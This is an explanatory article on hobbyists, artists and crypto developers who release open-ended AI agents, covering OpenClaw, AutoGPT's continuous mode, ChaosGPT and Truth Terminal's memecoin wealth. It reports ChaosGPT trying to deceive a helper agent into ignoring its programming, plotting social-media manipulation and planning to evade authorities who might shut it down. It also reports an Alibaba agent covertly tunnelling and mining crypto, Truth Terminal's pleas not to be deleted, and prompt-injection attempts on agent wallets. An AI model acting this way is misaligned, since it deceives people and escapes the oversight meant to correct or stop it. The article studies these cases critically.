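# People who deliberately release autonomous AI agents into the world

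## What does it mean to release an autonomous AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching the web, posting a message, writing code or making a payment. Most people who use agents give them a definite task and look at the result. Since 2023, some hobbyists, artists, crypto developers and researchers have instead given agents goals with no end point, often along with money and social-media accounts, and supervised them little or not at all. One of the earliest of these agents, ChaosGPT, had destroying humanity among its goals. In 2026, many such agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer day and night. The person who starts an agent is its operator, and the company whose language model it calls is the provider.

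### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or file an expense claim by itself. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program and gives that program tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. The program sends the model the goal and a description of the tools. When the model's reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back for another reply. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

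In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a user asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. On the first call, the model lists the steps and requests the first one, transcribing a photo. The program does this and returns the text. Further calls extract the vendor and amount, assign the expense to a category and submit it to the employer's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. That message is added to the transcript, so the next call begins with a problem that wasn't in the original request. This time, the model returns a question for the user about whether to look up the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again. The user agrees, and the loop continues until the receipts are submitted.

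Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the steps as it goes, from workflows, in which the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. An agent can therefore respond to a rejected hotel bill without anyone having written a rule for it.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as a function. The model takes a transcript *h* and produces an output *y* and a set of tool calls (*t*, *x*), where *t* is a tool and *x* is the text to give it. The program appends each result *r* to *h* and calls the model again. In many deployed agents, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the operator's machine does only the light work of assembling prompts and running tools.

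The receipts agent stops when it has filed the receipts. Willison treats such a stopping condition as part of the definition of "agent", and Anthropic notes that developers often also set a maximum number of rounds. An open-ended goal such as "make money" has no natural stopping point, so the loop continues until the money runs out or somebody ends it.

### The parts that let it act alone

The receipts agent also runs only when its user starts it, and it keeps no memory afterwards. An agent that runs unattended for weeks needs a few more parts, most of them simple.

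A language model retains nothing between sessions, so an agent needs a separate way to store memories. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the Bau Lab research group at Northeastern University, describes using plain text files. The agent keeps a daily log and occasionally copies what matters into a longer-lived file for later sessions.

A persona file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md, describes the agent's identity and how it should behave. The program includes this text in every call to the model, so a page of English can set an agent's tone, interests and limits. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) classes these limits as soft constraints, because only the model's interpretation of the text enforces them, and an attacker can bypass them by planting the right instructions in a message or web page. A check written into the program, such as one that blocks any payment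 above ten dollars, does not depend on the model's interpretation.

The scheduler starts the loop so that a person doesn't have to. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its scheduler, called the heartbeat, prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code word and the program sends no message. The owner can change the interval, limit the heartbeat to certain hours, or turn it off by setting the interval to zero.

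Accounts on email services, social media and code-hosting sites let the agent reach other people. Money is harder to arrange, since banks have to identify their customers. But software can hold a crypto wallet, a secret key that controls digital money, without a bank account or a legal identity. For that reason, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts wallets among the basic components of an agent that covers its own costs. Marino and Juels add in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) that no central authority can generally halt or reverse a crypto payment, and that the public record shows addresses without names. Authorities still have some control at the exchanges where people turn crypto into ordinary money.

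### What the operator gives up

Releasing an agent means letting it act on the open internet without a person approving each action. Releases vary widely, depending on which of five things the operator gives up: a bounded goal, control of the money, control of the accounts, approval of actions and the ability to switch the agent off.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. It illustrates this with one agent whose model, tools and request stay the same while its user takes five different roles: operator (who directs most of the work), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. Some people who release agents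 try to give up the off-switch too, which goes beyond the paper's five roles.

In one invented case, Maria, a dentist, has an AI assistant that arranges her meetings. In another, Jonas, a programmer with a free weekend, sets up an agent called Pip on a rented server, gives it $500 in crypto and tells it to become rich and famous.

| | Maria's calendar assistant | Jonas's agent, Pip |
|---|---|---|
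| Goal | Find a time for one meeting; finished once the meeting is in the calendar | Become rich and famous; never finished |
| Money | None; Maria pays a monthly subscription | Pip alone holds the wallet key and can spend all $500 |
| Accounts | Maria's own calendar, through a permission she can withdraw | An email address and a social-media profile; Pip has changed both passwords |
| Approval | Reads the calendar freely, asks before sending an invitation | None; Pip posts and pays at any hour |
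| Off-switch | Maria closes the app | Jonas can shut down the server, if he notices a reason to |

Anthropic gives an approval arrangement like Maria's as an example of the settings in its own products. Jonas could have kept more control by holding the wallet key himself and giving the agent ten dollars a day, or by reading its posts before they went out.

People can also lose the ability to shut down an agent gradually. Jonas can shut Pip down while he controls the server, though this helps little in the weeks when he forgets to check on it. He would lose most of that ability if Pip could pay for computing elsewhere and start a copy of itself. Qu and colleagues describe a similar spectrum. At one end, a human sponsor supplies the money, accounts and computing, and can end the agent by shutting down a process. At the other, which they call "launch-and-detach", the agent funds, moves and adapts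 itself, and no single party can easily stop it. They present launch-and-detach as a near-term possibility, not a description of existing agents.

Ordinary users are much closer to Maria. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that customers' agents took using the company's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved somewhere, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions without a full view of what customers had built, and they cover only one provider.

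Approval alone is a poor test of whether someone has released an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They watched the agent work instead of approving each action. A programmer who works this way on her own files, with a defined task, has kept the other four things.

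People like Jonas deliberately release their agents, whether for art, profit, research or amusement. Other agents get out of a company's tests by accident. Marino and Juels mention one that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing, which opened covert network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. Better containment might have prevented that, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to release an agent.

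### Why claims of autonomy need checking

Operators often have a reason to understate their own role. Some released agents promote memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no underlying business. The price of a memecoin depends on attention, and an agent that seems to have a will of its own attracts a lot of it. In early 2026, during the excitement over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one memecoin rose 1,800% on what *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) calls "the premise of machine sentience".

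The person behind a supposedly autonomous account may write the posts themselves. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and a security hole in Moltbook allowed humans to post as any agent on the site. A person can also influence an account more subtly by choosing among drafts. If Pip writes fifty posts a day and Jonas publishes only the strangest, his selection makes Pip seem strange, even though the model wrote every word. Jonas might also occasionally tell Pip to post about a particular subject but otherwise leave it alone.

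A person might also write an agent's instructions and then leave it to run. Even then, much of what the agent does can be traced to something a human wrote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days and identified six changes to the instruction files that agents fetched from the site. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step in the agents' checklist, and a redesign of that checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" had a similar origin. Li found the phrase in the site's instructions, which invited each agent to share something it had helped its human with.

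Li also tried to measure how many Moltbook agents were acting unprompted, using the timing of their posts. A scheduler wakes an unattended agent at set intervals, so its posts should be fairly regular, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

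These percentages are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of those occasions would score about 0.7 without any human involvement, so the autonomous share may well be higher than 15.3%. A person can also put promotional posts on a timer and be counted as autonomous. The main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that agents with attentive humans came back first, because every agent needed its operator to reconnect it. But the autonomous share then rose to 47.9% over the following days, which Li explains by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconnecting, contradicting the first explanation. The site's exposed database supports the broader finding that people influenced much of what looked spontaneous,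 since it showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports a similar view from interviews with core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, two major toolkits for building crypto agents. Contributors to both said that genuine autonomous execution is rare in current deployments. Two interviews are limited evidence, but the contributors would gain from saying the opposite.

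Outsiders can seldom tell from an agent's posts whether it is acting autonomously. Grigor and colleagues point out that whoever runs the machine can override the agent, impersonate it or show only selected outputs. A partial remedy is a secure enclave, hardware that runs a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which the hardware issues a cryptographic proof that a specific program is running inside a genuine enclave, and anyone can verify that proof from a distance. If Jonas put Pip and its wallet key in an enclave and left himself no back door, he could prove that he could no longer forge its posts or spend its money. He could still hold back its outputs or shut it down. The proof also would not cover what he did before launch, so an announcement by Pip that it was conscious would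 pass every check even if he had written that instruction into its persona file.

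## What did AutoGPT make possible, and what did ChaosGPT do with it?

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer, told it that it was HustleGPT, "an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and the sole goal of making as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without breaking the law. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) includes the full prompt, in which Fall offered to be the model's link to the physical world and to do everything it said, short of manual labour.

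GPT-4 now had an open-ended goal but no tools. It wrote suggestions in a chat window and Fall carried them out, so it was not yet an agent. It suggested Green Gadget Guru, a website that would earn commission by recommending eco-friendly products. Fall paid $8.16 for the domain and $29 for hosting, and GPT-4 suggested spending $40 on advertising, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*.

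Fall described each step on Twitter. By 19 March he had more than 96,000 followers, up from fewer than 4,000 a few weeks earlier, and other people were trying the "HustleGPT challenge". Fall said investors put in about $7,800 within four days, but the site had taken in only $130 by 22 March. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, found no advertisements or commission links that could have earned the $130. Every product category showed the same green T-shirt, and placeholder Latin filled the blog. Fall told her the site was an "AI directed website moving at human speed". On 12 April he announced that he would put his other work first, and angry followers accused him of grifting. A few months later the site's address returned an error.

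### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the Seattle venture-capital firm Untapped Capital, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a business co-founder and wondered whether software could do the human's share too. He told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he set out to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself. He then realised that his program worked better as a general tool for completing tasks. A friend named it BabyAGI, a joke about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

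BabyAGI is a program that works through a to-do list and adds to it as it goes. It prompts the model to do the first task, giving it the overall objective and the stored results of earlier tasks. A second prompt includes the result and asks for any new tasks that follow from it. A third puts the list in order, and the program moves on to the task now at the top. If the objective is to open a bakery, the first task might be to list the necessary permits. The result might add two more tasks: finding out what each permit costs and writing to the health department. Nakajima described the idea to Fast Company as two ChatGPTs talking to each other, one setting the tasks and the other doing them.

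A pared-down version was only 105 lines of code, which helped it spread. Nakajima's original could write the letter to the health department but couldn't send it, because it had no way to act on its answers. Other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet.

AutoGPT could do so from the start. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. Fast Company reported that he had originally wanted an agent to email him the day's AI news, but found that language models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. AutoGPT's example agent, Chef-GPT, had the job of building and managing businesses to increase its net worth, which is close to what Fall had asked of GPT-4. Richards hoped that AutoGPT would prevent mass unemployment by giving everyone their own team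 of agents, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*.

Early users mostly gave it modest work, such as researching products, preparing for podcasts or writing and testing software.

### How continuous mode removed the human

To start an AutoGPT agent, the user typed a name, a role and up to five goals. The program sent these to the model with a list of available commands, including searching the web, saving files, running code and starting a helper agent. The model had to reply in a fixed format, with its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism, and one command for the program to run.

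Futurism transcribed the first reply in the table from ChaosGPT. The other is an invented example of what an agent with the goal of finding good headphones might produce.

| Part of the reply | Headphone agent | ChaosGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | Find out which headphones reviewers recommend | Find the most destructive weapons available to humans |
| Reasoning | Reviews will narrow the choice | Knowing the weapons will make it possible to plan their use |
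| Plan | Search for reviews, compare prices, save a shortlist | Search for the weapons, write an article about them, work them into a long-term strategy |
| Criticism | Some reviews may be disguised advertising | Other GPT agents will have to help |
| Command | Google search | Google search |

The same model wrote the criticism and the plan in the same reply, so the criticism wasn't an independent check. The user provided that check, since the program stopped and waited after printing each reply. According to the instructions published with the software, *Auto-GPT*, users could type "NEXT COMMAND" to authorise the next action or "exit" to quit.

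Anyone who found this tedious could add the word "continuous" to the command that started the program, and it would no longer wait. The developers marked this option with a skull and advised against it, warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The user could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C. AutoGPT's later user guide repeats the warning and lists a setting that ends continuous mode after a chosen number of rounds.

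Continuous mode could also be expensive. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens of input, about 750 words, and 6 cents for every 1,000 tokens of output. At those rates, a round that used 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost 15 cents. An agent completing two such rounds a minute would spend $18 an hour, even if it was repeating the same failed search. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of such agents. He added that it was easy to imagine versions that would be hard to control.

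### What ChaosGPT did

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards published AutoGPT, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video about 25 minutes long. Its description called ChaosGPT a modified version of AutoGPT, according to Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt* [sic]. The anonymous operator had switched on continuous mode and given the agent the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", as reported in Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?*

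ChaosGPT started with five goals: destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and becoming immortal. Each came with an explanation. A user copied these explanations into *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum. The first described humanity as a threat to the AI's survival, and the third described the AI as enjoying destruction "for its own amusement or experimentation".

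The first search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what followed. ChaosGPT's output proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It later started a helper agent running GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and prompted it to research deadly weapons. The helper's output said that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to deceive the helper and instructed it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

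Both models came from the same company, but the helper probably refused because it had received a request about weapons without the role and five goals that preceded it in ChaosGPT's own transcript.

ChaosGPT's first run produced two tweets. One was a question about what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba. The other called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said they must be eliminated. The account had 19 followers when Vice first reported on it.

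Within days, the operator posted a second video on YouTube, titled "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. The output ranked the agent's five goals by how achievable they were: destroying humanity would require power and resources "which I currently do not have", global dominance was inefficient, and manipulation was possible straight away. The new plan, as Harrison Dupré describes it in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, was to read the comments on the agent's tweets, reply to encourage supporters, research manipulation techniques and use them on social media. According to the output's criticism section, the agent's methods should be legal, and it should avoid exposure to authorities who might shut it down.

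The model had picked the only item on the operator's list that it could attempt, although some of this looks like an agent learning from failure. The explanation attached to the fourth goal already mentioned controlling people's emotions through social media, and Twitter was the only place where ChaosGPT had an audience.

On 9 April the account replied to people who had written to it. It promised one admirer that supporters would "be rewarded under our rule" and told another that shedding his humanity would not be enough. It also urged someone who had apparently started a rival called CounterChaosGPT to keep it running and share any useful details. The account grew to about 10,000 followers. Harrison Dupré judged that most were there to watch, and saw far more derision than praise in the comments. The growth more likely came from news coverage than from the agent's persuasion, because the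 account had only 19 followers when the coverage began.

### Which model, and how much of it was the operator?

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. NDTV wrote that it was based on GPT-4, while The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* named GPT-3.5. The video's description mentioned only OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which programs call its models.

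AutoGPT's design may explain the confusion. By default, it used GPT-4 for the main agent and GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs such as summarising files, but it also had a GPT-3.5-only setting for people without access to GPT-4. If Vice's account of the video is right, the helper was GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is the better guess for the main agent, as one user on OpenAI's forum also thought, but the operator could have chosen either.

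It is also unclear how far the agent acted alone. According to Futurism, it could browse the internet, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents and run code, but the list does not include a tool for posting to Twitter. The operator may have added one, since this was a modified version, or may have copied the tweets by hand. Harrison Dupré presumed that a person had uploaded the second video. News reports described ChaosGPT as "still working" between the two videos, on the grounds that continuous mode never stops, but a program on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid. One forum user asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" Somebody starting the program now and then could equally have produced the two videos and a few days of tweets.

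The operator gave up a bounded goal and approval of each action, two of the five things whose loss distinguishes a released agent. The operator could still switch the agent off and, as far as anyone can tell, still controlled the accounts and the money.

Twitter seems to have banned the account, though the evidence is a passing remark on OpenAI's forum that gives no date or reason. Vice called the operator an anonymous programmer, and Outlook Business reported that people knew little about the creator. The operator's name does not appear to have become public since.

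### Why it achieved nothing

ChaosGPT started with a fact that anyone can find in an encyclopedia and had no way to use it to get a weapon. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, concluded that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. It had no funds of its own and no access to any important system. Running code helps an attacker only if the attacker can find and exploit a weakness, and a forum user pointed out that the agent was no better at this than an ordinary hacker. It also depended on OpenAI for all its reasoning, so the company could have ended the project by cancelling one customer's access.

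Better access would not have made up for the poor planning. The Center for AI Safety noted that agents of this kind struggled with long-term plans and repeated their own mistakes. This was partly because the version of GPT-4 that most developers could use read about 6,000 words at a time, so AutoGPT had to keep older material in files or a database and retrieve whatever looked relevant. If it failed to retrieve the record of an unsuccessful search, the model might propose the same search again, and users often saw their agents repeat steps without making progress.

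Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 50-step task about 8% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents do sometimes recover, but destroying humanity would take far more than 50 steps. A person who approves each action can catch a mistake, but in continuous mode the agent ran without that approval.

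These were the limits of 2023 systems, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026. The strongest agents of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some also run for weeks, with stored memories and a scheduler to wake them.

### A joke or a warning?

A user of AutoGPT's chat server posted the first video with the comment "This is not funny." Vice's reporter disagreed, because the agent could do little more than use Google and tweet. Many people on OpenAI's forum also took it as comedy. One suspected clickbait. Another observed that ChaosGPT was making all the classic villain's mistakes, perhaps because the model had learned about world domination from films and cartoons, where mostly villains attempt it. On this view, the model was playing a part its operator had written, and its secret plans were funny because the account published them.

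Others on the forum wanted someone to shut it down immediately. One feared that an agent able to run its own code might eventually break into something dangerous, if not with GPT-4, then with a successor. That user had opposed the six-month pause in AI development that researchers and executives had called for that spring, but wrote that ChaosGPT had changed their mind. Some people who worried about AI risk were glad of the experiment because, if agents were this easy to build, they preferred to see what went wrong while the damage was small.

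*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls ChaosGPT "merely a warning", because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. But the paper overstates what the agent did. It says ChaosGPT "compiled research on nuclear weapons", when the agent had only run some Google searches. It also describes the project as bypassing the model's safety filters, although web searches about a famous bomb and rude tweets about humanity would hardly have tested them.

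Futurism found the ChaosGPT experiment worrying mostly because of the human motives behind it. The Center for AI Safety was also mainly concerned with people, and connected the experiment with the unilateralist's curse, in which an act that anyone can perform alone will happen if just one person favours it. If somebody built an AI capable of severe harm, a single user could ask it to cause that harm.

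The two readings are compatible. The people who laughed were right that the agent was harmless, and ChaosGPT also shows that somebody would give the software a destructive instruction within a week of getting it. It is weaker evidence about what that person wanted. Anyone who had used GPT-4 for an afternoon could guess that it would not obtain a nuclear weapon, so the operator could expect an entertaining video at almost no risk. The operator might never have given the same five goals to a system able to carry them out.

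## How did Truth Terminal and other agents come to hold money, and who was in control?

ChaosGPT had no money of its own. By October 2024, news reports were calling another agent, Truth Terminal, the first AI millionaire. It posted jokes and musings on X (formerly Twitter), and strangers had given it more than $1 million in crypto tokens. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, held the wallet and chose which posts went out.

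### How Truth Terminal began

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In early 2024 he began having long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, about subjects such as consciousness. Solana's *Slop World* describes how Ayrey got the model to stop acting like a helpful assistant by treating it as a cautious being with interests of its own and going a little further with each message.

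This took up his evenings, so he automated it. On 19 March he launched Infinite Backrooms, a website for conversations between two copies of Claude. He had prompted one to dwell on self-awareness and the other to simulate a computer. Ayrey said that roughly a third of about 9,000 conversations drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. One conversation produced a religion based on "goatse", an obscene photograph people used to shock each other on the early web. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Ayrey published a mock-academic paper about the religion in April, with Claude as co-author.

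Ayrey then tried to make a copy of himself that could talk to Claude for ever. He took Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and alter, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on text from his own side of the Backrooms project, mainly his chats with Claude. But a mistake in his code over-represented the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, so the model learned mostly from Ayrey at his most provocative. It wrote obscene jokes, theories about memes and pleas not to be deleted.

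The pleas are weak evidence that the model wanted anything. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that the model was trained on perhaps 500 megabytes of text, and that he had spent months talking to Claude about consciousness and disappearing into the void.

Ayrey gave the model an X account on 17 June 2024, according to Blockworks. The account had a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, found it.

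### Andreessen's $50,000

Andreessen joked with the account, flattered it and posted "FREE @truth_terminal". In early July the two negotiated a grant in public. The agent's requests included $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up", as quoted in Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

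Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men were playing up a good story. The claim about what Andreessen knew is an inference, but a safe one, since he runs a firm that invests in crypto and would know that somebody had to hold the key. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the agent towards Andreessen. The Information's reporting suggests otherwise, since it says Andreessen followed the account first, seemingly out of nowhere.

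The agent was already posting about making more money. In a conversation that Daily Dot quotes, its goals included improving itself, getting more computing power, raising $5 million by launching a token, writing fart jokes and planting forests. It had also suggested to Andreessen that only people who interacted with it enough should be allowed to buy the token. Some users quickly began replying to its posts as often as they could, hoping to qualify.

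### Who created GOAT?

That autumn the account posted repeatedly about "Goatseus Maximus", a figure from its religion. On 10 October someone created a memecoin called GOAT, after the figure, on pump.fun. The website lets anyone create a token on the Solana blockchain, a public record of who holds which tokens. An X user then asked the agent for a wallet address, and it gave one. The wallet received about 1.93 million of the billion GOAT in existence as gifts, and the account endorsed the token.

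Over the next few days, a story spread that the AI had created the coin. Protos called the story fake news and reported Ayrey's statement that neither he nor Truth Terminal had created the coin. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) credits an anonymous developer. The agent could not have created the coin alone, because it only produced text. The mistake is understandable, since the agent had been posting about a token launch for three months.

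Nobody has publicly identified the developer. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, adds that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar, but this is not nearly enough to show that he was involved.

GOAT's market value, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence, began at about $4,000 and had passed $225 million five days later. On 20 October the price reached 52 cents, making the agent's 1.93 million tokens worth $1 million. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* puts the peak at $1.36 on 17 November, when the whole supply was nominally worth about $1.36 billion.

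### What Ayrey controlled

Squiffs described the X account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey said the agent wrote its posts without his intervention. But Blockworks reported that he approved the posts, and Lazar reported that he filtered out racism and picked which messages the agent would answer.

Ayrey told Agnew how he worked with the model: "I select branches". This largely reconciles these accounts. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in many ways, called branches. Ayrey looked through the branches, kept the parts that interested him and had the model continue from there. The model wrote the words and Ayrey decided which of them the public saw, much as Jonas might choose among Pip's fifty drafts.

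This leaves open how far Ayrey was responsible for the agent's endorsement of GOAT. The Information says that the agent promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, but Squiffs reports that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the agent into discussing it. Ayrey later complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he could choose from promoted some token. So he probably didn't have to steer the agent towards promotion, though he could have chosen to post nothing.

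He also held the log-ins to the X account. He told followers that he did not post to it himself and had deleted only two of its posts, both containing the goatse image. Protos adds that he could change the agent's code or shut it down whenever he liked.

Ayrey wrote that Truth Terminal's wallet was "managed by me" and that he would not touch its tokens until he had set up a transparent way to make decisions about them. Many people planted instructions in their messages to trick the agent into sending them its funds. Lazar points out that this could not work, because the agent could only act through Ayrey. Ayrey himself was easier to attack, and he told *Slop World* that a man in Australia had hacked him, swindled crypto buyers and gambled away the money in online casinos.

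On 23 October Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked the agent whether its human creator fully controlled its wallet, and offered to set up one that it could control itself. The agent had posted that it had "no personal autonomy because I have no wallet". It replied to the offer by asking what species "Russell" was, possibly a reference to Armstrong's dog. The price of a memecoin named Russell surged. That same month, the makers of another agent, TEE_HEE, tried to lock themselves out of its accounts so that only the agent could control them.

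### How attention turns into money

Suppose Jonas's agent, Pip, makes a joke about pigeons that a lot of people share. The money could then arrive as follows.

1. A stranger creates a billion tokens called PIGEON, which costs almost nothing, and keeps a large share.
2. The stranger sends 50 million of them to Pip's wallet. Pip doesn't have to accept them, because anyone who knows a crypto address can send tokens to it.
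3. The stranger and other early buyers send Pip messages about PIGEON. The messages become part of Pip's transcript, so the model is likely to write about PIGEON too.
4. Pip's followers see the posts and buy. When the price reaches one cent, Pip's gift is nominally worth $500,000.
5. News sites report that an AI owns half a million dollars. More people follow Pip, some of them buy PIGEON, and other strangers create tokens of their own and send Pip a share.

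Pip has not needed any trading skill, and Jonas has not needed to do anything, although he can speed things up by publishing the posts that mention tokens.

*Slop World* reports that scammers and fans created thousands of memecoins in honour of Truth Terminal. The most successful, Fartcoin, had a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. People constantly badgered the agent for a mention, and it once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw it into a bath with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its interactions with crypto accounts.

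The price also depended on people believing that the agent was autonomous. When a post contained a spelling mistake, traders suspected that a human had written it, and GOAT fell from 40 cents to 20 in a day, according to BeInCrypto. The drop erased about $200 million of its market value. Ayrey correctly explained that language models make typing errors because they imitate text that contains them, and the price recovered to 33 cents. The episode shows how much the operator's statements could affect the token's value.

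The creator of a memecoin and the earliest buyers gain if they sell while others are still buying. Trading sites collect fees either way. The agent's operator gets publicity and, if he controls the agent's wallet, the gifts sent to it. Ayrey had personally received 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October. He said then that he had sold none of it and would not trade on what he knew about the project. Together, he and the agent held about 0.3% of the supply, so most of the gains went to other people.

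Late buyers pay for this. Someone who put $1,000 into GOAT at its peak would have had about $14 left in April 2026. By August, the price was 99% below the peak and the market value was about $14 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

### Ayrey's purpose and the foundation

Ayrey started Truth Terminal as an art project, but he also describes it as a way to study and influence AI. He told Agnew that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls", because future models will learn from what people and machines publish now. He therefore wants to fill the internet with hopeful text about the future. *Slop World* describes the theory behind his research lab, Upward Spiral, which is that a wide variety of well-meaning AIs would limit the damage any bad one could do. He thinks this is safer than relying on a few models from large companies.

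There is no evidence that his theory works, and an agent known for an obscene meme and a speculative bubble seems an odd way to promote it. But he does seem to believe it, since he was already studying how ideas spread between models in March 2024, months before anyone gave the agent money. He also sounded sincerely worried when he told Agnew that Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler" and that many people were making a lot of money from "a baby".

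In October 2024 Ayrey promised to transfer the wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)", and in January 2025 he announced the Truth Terminal Foundation. The move had a practical purpose, since the law treated the tokens as his personal property and he might therefore owe tax on sums that existed only on paper. *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* put the portfolio at $43 million, spread across more than 500 tokens. A single gift of 90,000 BORI tokens made up more than half of that value. Selling such holdings would have made their price collapse.

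The foundation manages the wallets and the intellectual property, and human custodians enter into contracts on the agent's behalf. According to ChainCatcher, Ayrey called this a short-term arrangement and said the eventual aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. By then, the agent's finance committee had accepted an anonymous offer for 15 million of its Fartcoin tokens, worth about $22 million at the market price two days later. The buyer had to agree not to sell in a way that would disturb the market. Some of the proceeds went into GOAT.

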